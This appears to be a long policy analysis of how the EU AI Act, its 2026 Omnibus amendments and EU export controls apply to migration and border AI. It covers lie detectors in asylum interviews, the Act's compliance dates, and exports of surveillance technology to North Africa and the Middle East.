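The coalition also said that the Act enables dangerous systems. Classifying a system as high-risk does not authorise its use, since Annex III covers migration AI only "in so far as" other EU or national law permits it. Recital 1 offers the coalition a better argument, because it says that the Act prevents member states from restricting AI unless the Act explicitly lets them. A government that wanted to ban lie detectors at its border might have to justify the ban under asylum or data protection law. Recital 9 leaves some room for national laws that pursue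 other public interests, so the obstacle may not be large.

### When the rules apply

The coalition said the Act would take "between two to five years to enter into force". It entered into force on 1 August 2024, less than five months later. The coalition evidently meant the dates from which the rules apply, but the range was wrong for those too. The bans applied from February 2025, within a year of the statement, while the last deadline for the databases is almost seven years after it. Someone who believed the statement might have thought that the bans offered no protection in 2025.

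The coalition's statement was closer to the final law on the databases. Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, AI components of these databases put into service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030. Annex X lists the databases, which include the coalition's three examples (Eurodac, ETIAS and the Schengen Information System), the Visa Information System, the Entry/Exit System and a system for finding criminal records of non-EU nationals. It also lists the rules that link them. The Article 5 bans already apply to all of these systems. The delay is long for systems that affect so many people, but the Commission's draft had set no fixed deadline for existing components.

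The coalition overlooked a similar delay that affects many more systems. Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems that public authorities already use when the rules start to apply have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before then. An asylum office's existing software therefore has almost as long to comply as Eurodac.

The AI Omnibus then postponed the rules for new systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

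| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans discussed above | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for new Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' existing systems | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged, but more systems count as existing |
| High-risk duties for existing components of EU databases | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

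The Omnibus delayed the start of the high-risk rules, which gave authorities 16 more months to introduce systems that then have until August 2030 to comply (third row). A recital extends this to later copies of the same model. If one unit was lawfully on the market or in use before December 2027, a border force could buy more in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, as long as the design stayed the same.

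### A lie detector in an asylum interview

Suppose that in 2028 a border authority starts using a newly developed system in asylum interviews. The system analyses the applicant's face and voice and gives the officer a credibility score.

The Act doesn't ban the system. It probably counts as emotion recognition, which the Act defines to include inferring "intentions" from biometric data, but that ban covers only workplaces and schools, and the interview room is neither the applicant's workplace nor a school. The system is high-risk under point 7 of Annex III, which lists "polygraphs or similar tools". In one of the Commission's examples, which is almost identical, border guards interview a traveller while software supplies a "supplementary credibility indicator". The supplier couldn't rely on the exception for preparatory tasks, which might cover software that only cleans up the recording,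 but not software that judges whether the speaker is lying.

The authority would still need a legal basis for using the tool. Under Recital 60 of the EU AI Act, migration AI should also comply with the procedural rules of EU visa and asylum law. The supplier would have to manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias and test that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. There is little good evidence that software can detect lies, so honest testing ought to keep the tool off the market. But the supplier designs and runs the tests, and the Act doesn't separately require that the theory behind the tool be scientifically sound. On this point the coalition's case for a ban remains strong, because a ban wouldn't depend on test results.

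The regulator could find the system in the database, but the public couldn't. National bodies that protect fundamental rights could ask for its documentation. The applicant should also be told about the system, because Article 26 requires authorities to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and Article 50 requires them to tell people who are exposed to emotion recognition. Both articles have exceptions or special rules for criminal law enforcement, so the applicant might be told less if the interview was also a smuggling investigation.

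If the authority refused the claim based on the score, Article 86 would entitle the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can restrict this right. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 therefore matters only where the EU's data protection rules give no right to an explanation.

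The applicant could also complain to the regulator under Article 85, but neither article lets anyone overturn the refusal. For that, the applicant would have to appeal under asylum law. The Act leaves existing remedies intact, and an explanation that showed heavy reliance on a dubious score could be valuable evidence in an appeal if it arrived before the deadline. The coalition didn't mention this benefit in March 2024.

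If the authority had instead installed the same system in November 2027, a month before the high-risk rules began to apply, Article 111 as worded would give it until August 2030 to comply. An applicant subjected to the system in 2029 might have to rely on asylum and data protection law alone.

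## Domínguez de Olazábal's own record and the export of surveillance technology

In March 2024 the coalition also complained that the AI Act does not address exports, the issue closest to Domínguez de Olazábal's own work. She was previously EU advocacy officer at the Palestinian digital-rights organisation 7amleh (the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media), according to Tech Policy Press' *Itxaso Domínguez De Olazábal*. Her work there included the effects of EU digital laws on people outside the EU.

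### Her career and field

She has also worked in the European Parliament and the EU Delegation to Egypt, according to EDRi, and teaches international relations at Sciences Po Paris and two Spanish universities. Her research covers racial capitalism and "tech colonialism", with a focus on the Mediterranean, South-West Asia and North Africa. It overlaps with the coalition's analysis of race and borders, but that isn't evidence that she helped write the coalition's statements.

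She had joined EDRi by spring 2024. Her EDRi author page, *Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal*, includes a post on Meta's plan to charge users for privacy, from shortly before the EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on such charges in April 2024. 7amleh published her paper on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, that month, so the exact date of her move is uncertain.

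At EDRi she works on data protection, commercial surveillance, consumer law and digital trade. EDPS's *Itxaso Dominguez*, a short biography from the EU's data protection supervisor, also lists state surveillance and the role of security forces in content moderation. Her colleague Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun works on AI. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus reopened both the AI Act and the EU's data protection rules. In its press release on the proposal, *Commission's Digital Omnibus is a major rollback of EU digital protections* (2025), EDRi offered journalists Domínguez de Olazábal as its expert on data protection and Tiyavorabun as its expert on AI. The two fields overlap, since EDRi also objected in the release that the changes to data protection law would let companies train AI on people's most intimate data.

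Other staff represented EDRi in #ProtectNotSurveil, and the coalition's statements are collective texts rather than her own. Texts on her author pages may also be collective. Her EDRi page, *Itxaso Domínguez*, for example, lists an open letter on data protection from 121 organisations, academics, companies and other experts. The page also lists a post on digital trade, which is closer to AI. It warns that EU trade deals could block oversight of software that companies and governments use on people.

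### The 7amleh paper of July 2024

Her clearest connection to the AI Act's treatment of migrants is an interview she gave for a position paper that 7amleh (2024) released on 23 July. Afef Abrougui wrote the paper, drawing on desk research, legal analysis and interviews with two experts, Domínguez de Olazábal and Meredith Veit of the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The interviews were meant to consolidate the findings and recommendations.

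Abrougui doesn't quote Domínguez de Olazábal or credit any particular point to her. The paper is therefore evidence that 7amleh consulted her, but not of what she said about exports, exemptions or migration authorities. She may have influenced the approach more than the details, because the paper followed Domínguez de Olazábal's study of the Digital Services Act and applied the same question to a different law. She had also worked for 7amleh, so her interview was not an independent check on its work.

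In *The European Union's AI Act and its Implications for Palestinian Digital Rights*, Abrougui pointed out that nearly 11,600 Palestinians applied for asylum in the EU in 2023, two-thirds more than the year before. She worried about them and about journalists and campaigners who need a visa to speak at a conference. She argued that if officials already associate support for Palestinians with terrorism or antisemitism, automated systems will reproduce that association.

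Her example was Ghassan Abu Sittah, a doctor whom Germany refused entry in April 2024, when he was due to speak at a pro-Palestinian conference in Berlin. The police imposed a one-year ban that applied in 29 countries under shared border rules. A court later overturned it. Nothing in Abrougui's account suggests that AI played a part in the case.

Abrougui asked migration authorities to disclose what data they feed into systems that help decide visa, asylum and residence applications, including whether they use applicants' social media posts. This demand is much smaller than the coalition's call for bans, but it addresses a gap, since the public can't see these authorities' entries in the EU database. But like the coalition, she overstated how easily governments could invoke national security to escape the Act.

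### How a banned system can leave the EU

Abrougui's main legal point was that EU companies can export systems that the Act bans at home. She was right.

Suppose an EU company sells an interior ministry in North Africa software that infers people's religion from their faces. Article 5 bans such software, but the ban applies only to activities within the Act's scope:

- The Act covers suppliers that put a system on the EU market or into service in the EU. This sale does neither.
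- It covers users of AI based in the EU. Here the user is the foreign ministry.
- It covers suppliers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. The ministry keeps the results for itself.

The AI Act therefore does not prohibit the sale. The answer might be different if the company ran the software for the ministry from an office in the EU, because the company could then count as the user.

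The same gap applies to high-risk systems. Abrougui quotes a civil society statement of April 2024 which objected that exported systems don't have to meet the Act's technical and transparency requirements. A company that also sells its product in Europe will have to test it for customers there, but it could sell an untested version elsewhere.

Parliament had tried to close part of the gap in its June 2023 position, published on EUR-Lex, which would have applied the Act to EU-based suppliers that sell Article 5 systems outside the EU. The final law left this out. The amendment would have mattered for emotion recognition at borders, which Parliament also wanted to ban. It would have done less about facial recognition, because the ban on live facial recognition covers its use, not its sale. It did not cover exports of high-risk systems.

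During the negotiations, Amnesty International accused lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard". In its *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, Mher Hakobyan said that China had used surveillance systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies in programmes targeting Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group. He also said that police in occupied East Jerusalem used cameras from a Dutch company.

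It is hard to establish why the negotiators dropped the amendment. Amnesty reported their reluctance but not their reasons. The scope of the Act was on the agenda for the negotiating session of 2 and 3 October 2023. In a note preparing for that session, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Council's presidency asked governments how far they could compromise on national security, open-source software and references to democracy. It did not ask about exports. One plausible explanation is that the Act works like a product-safety law for the EU market and the EU already had separate export controls, but this is an inference.

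In 2026, lawmakers used the AI Omnibus to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but again did not restrict exports. Nine organisations, including EDRi, Amnesty and Access Now, criticised this in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) as a "selective recognition of harms". The paper is another collective text and doesn't name Domínguez de Olazábal.

### What export controls catch

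A 2021 EU regulation controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. It can require a licence to export "cyber-surveillance items". According to 7amleh's *How EU Funding and Exports of High-risk AI Systems* (2026), these must be specially designed for covert surveillance by monitoring or extracting data from information and telecommunication systems.

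Spyware that secretly copies someone's messages fits this definition well. A camera in plain view at a checkpoint may not fit it, even if AI analyses the footage. A lie detector used to question a traveller face to face is hardly covert.

Even when a product fits, much depends on national governments. An exporter may need a licence if the authorities tell it that the buyer might use the product for internal repression or serious human rights violations, but the regulation does not give clear guidance on what counts as "serious". All member states must agree before new surveillance technologies are added to the controls. Exporters must have an internal compliance programme, but 7amleh objected that this falls short of international standards for human rights due diligence. It also cited a December 2025 study by the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which found that governments disclosed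 too little about licensing and that nobody systematically monitored how buyers used the products.

Licensing has an advantage over the AI Act's approach because it can take account of the buyer. The same fingerprint reader may be fairly harmless at one airport and dangerous in the hands of a government looking for dissidents. But this helps little with software that is objectionable whoever buys it, such as software that guesses people's religion. Banning its export would be simpler and wouldn't depend on predicting what a foreign ministry will do.

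A third law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires large companies to look for human rights harm linked to their business. As adopted in 2024, it was to apply to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. Abrougui wanted to extend it to smaller technology firms. In November 2025 Parliament voted to narrow it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover.

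### EU-funded border technology in the Middle East and North Africa

Exports are only one way European surveillance technology reaches other countries. For its 2026 report, 7amleh also looked at EU migration funding and EU money for Israeli technology and weapons companies. It studied Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco, Palestine and Tunisia through desk research and interviews with Andreina De Leo, a researcher at Maastricht University, and Chris Jones, the director of Statewatch. It did not interview Domínguez de Olazábal.

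The EU's main fund for cooperation with non-EU countries sets aside roughly 10 percent for migration and forced displacement. In 2023 and 2024 the EU also made agreements with Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia that tied aid to migration control. EU-funded projects in the region have included biometric systems, traveller screening, "smart" gates and maritime surveillance.

The EU discloses little about what these systems can do, so 7amleh concluded only that some of them were "likely" to use AI. It gave three reasons. The EU uses AI at its own borders and probably promotes similar methods abroad. Some project descriptions point to AI; for example, smart gates use facial recognition. And the region has few rules that would prevent it. Only the project descriptions are direct evidence, because weak regulation allows a government to use AI but doesn't show that it does.

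7amleh's director was less cautious when he summarised the research a month later. Nashif (2026), in *Research reveals that EU AI rules stop at its borders*, wrote that the transfer of biometric and screening systems "followed" the agreements of 2023 and 2024. But 7amleh's source for traveller screening is a Privacy International briefing from 2019, so at least some of this funding came before those agreements.

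7amleh cites investigations that found that EU-funded security forces in North Africa had beaten, raped and tortured migrants. It also describes how Moroccan authorities broke up migrant camps, which the Spanish organisation PorCausa considers one reason why so many people tried to cross into Spain on 24 June 2022. Moroccan police killed dozens of them. This is strong evidence of abuse and a good reason not to give such forces better tracking tools, but it doesn't show that they used AI in these abuses.

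The report's cases of direct exports are more specific:

| Place | Company | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Scati (Spain) | 349 security cameras at a university, installed in 2017 |
| Egypt | IDEMIA (France) | 2020 agreement with a military-owned company to make face, fingerprint and iris recognition devices |
| Morocco | IDEMIA (France) | National digital identity system |
| Lebanon | Thales (France) | 2025 agreement on passenger controls at Beirut airport, including fingerprint recognition |
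| East Jerusalem | TKH (Netherlands) | Cameras that Amnesty considered likely to be part of an Israeli facial recognition network |

Nashif wants the AI Act to cover exports of both banned and high-risk systems. A ban on exporting Article 5 systems would probably have stopped none of these sales, because companies can sell cameras and fingerprint readers in the EU too. Applying the high-risk rules would do more, at least for facial recognition, since suppliers would have to test and document their systems. But a government could still use a facial recognition system that passed every test to track its critics.

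The Act would cover even less of the military technology in the report because of its military exemption, and extending the Act to exports would not by itself change that. For example, the Israeli company Xtend received €50,000 in EU research money in 2020 to improve a drone system, and in 2025 won a contract to supply the Israeli military with thousands of assault drones.

Jones described another route that no export rule would cover. The EU can persuade other governments to copy its high-tech model of border security, and they can then buy the equipment from anyone. He called this "security ideology transfer".

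Migration funding should be easier to control than private sales, since the EU decides how to spend it. But the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had signed its 2023 agreement with Tunisia without a formal human rights impact assessment. The Commission had made an internal assessment instead and refused to publish even a summary, saying the contents were confidential. De Leo told 7amleh that the Commission has to answer the Ombudsman but doesn't have to change what it does. The money also often passes through member states before it reaches a project, which she said lets institutions blame each other when something goes wrong.
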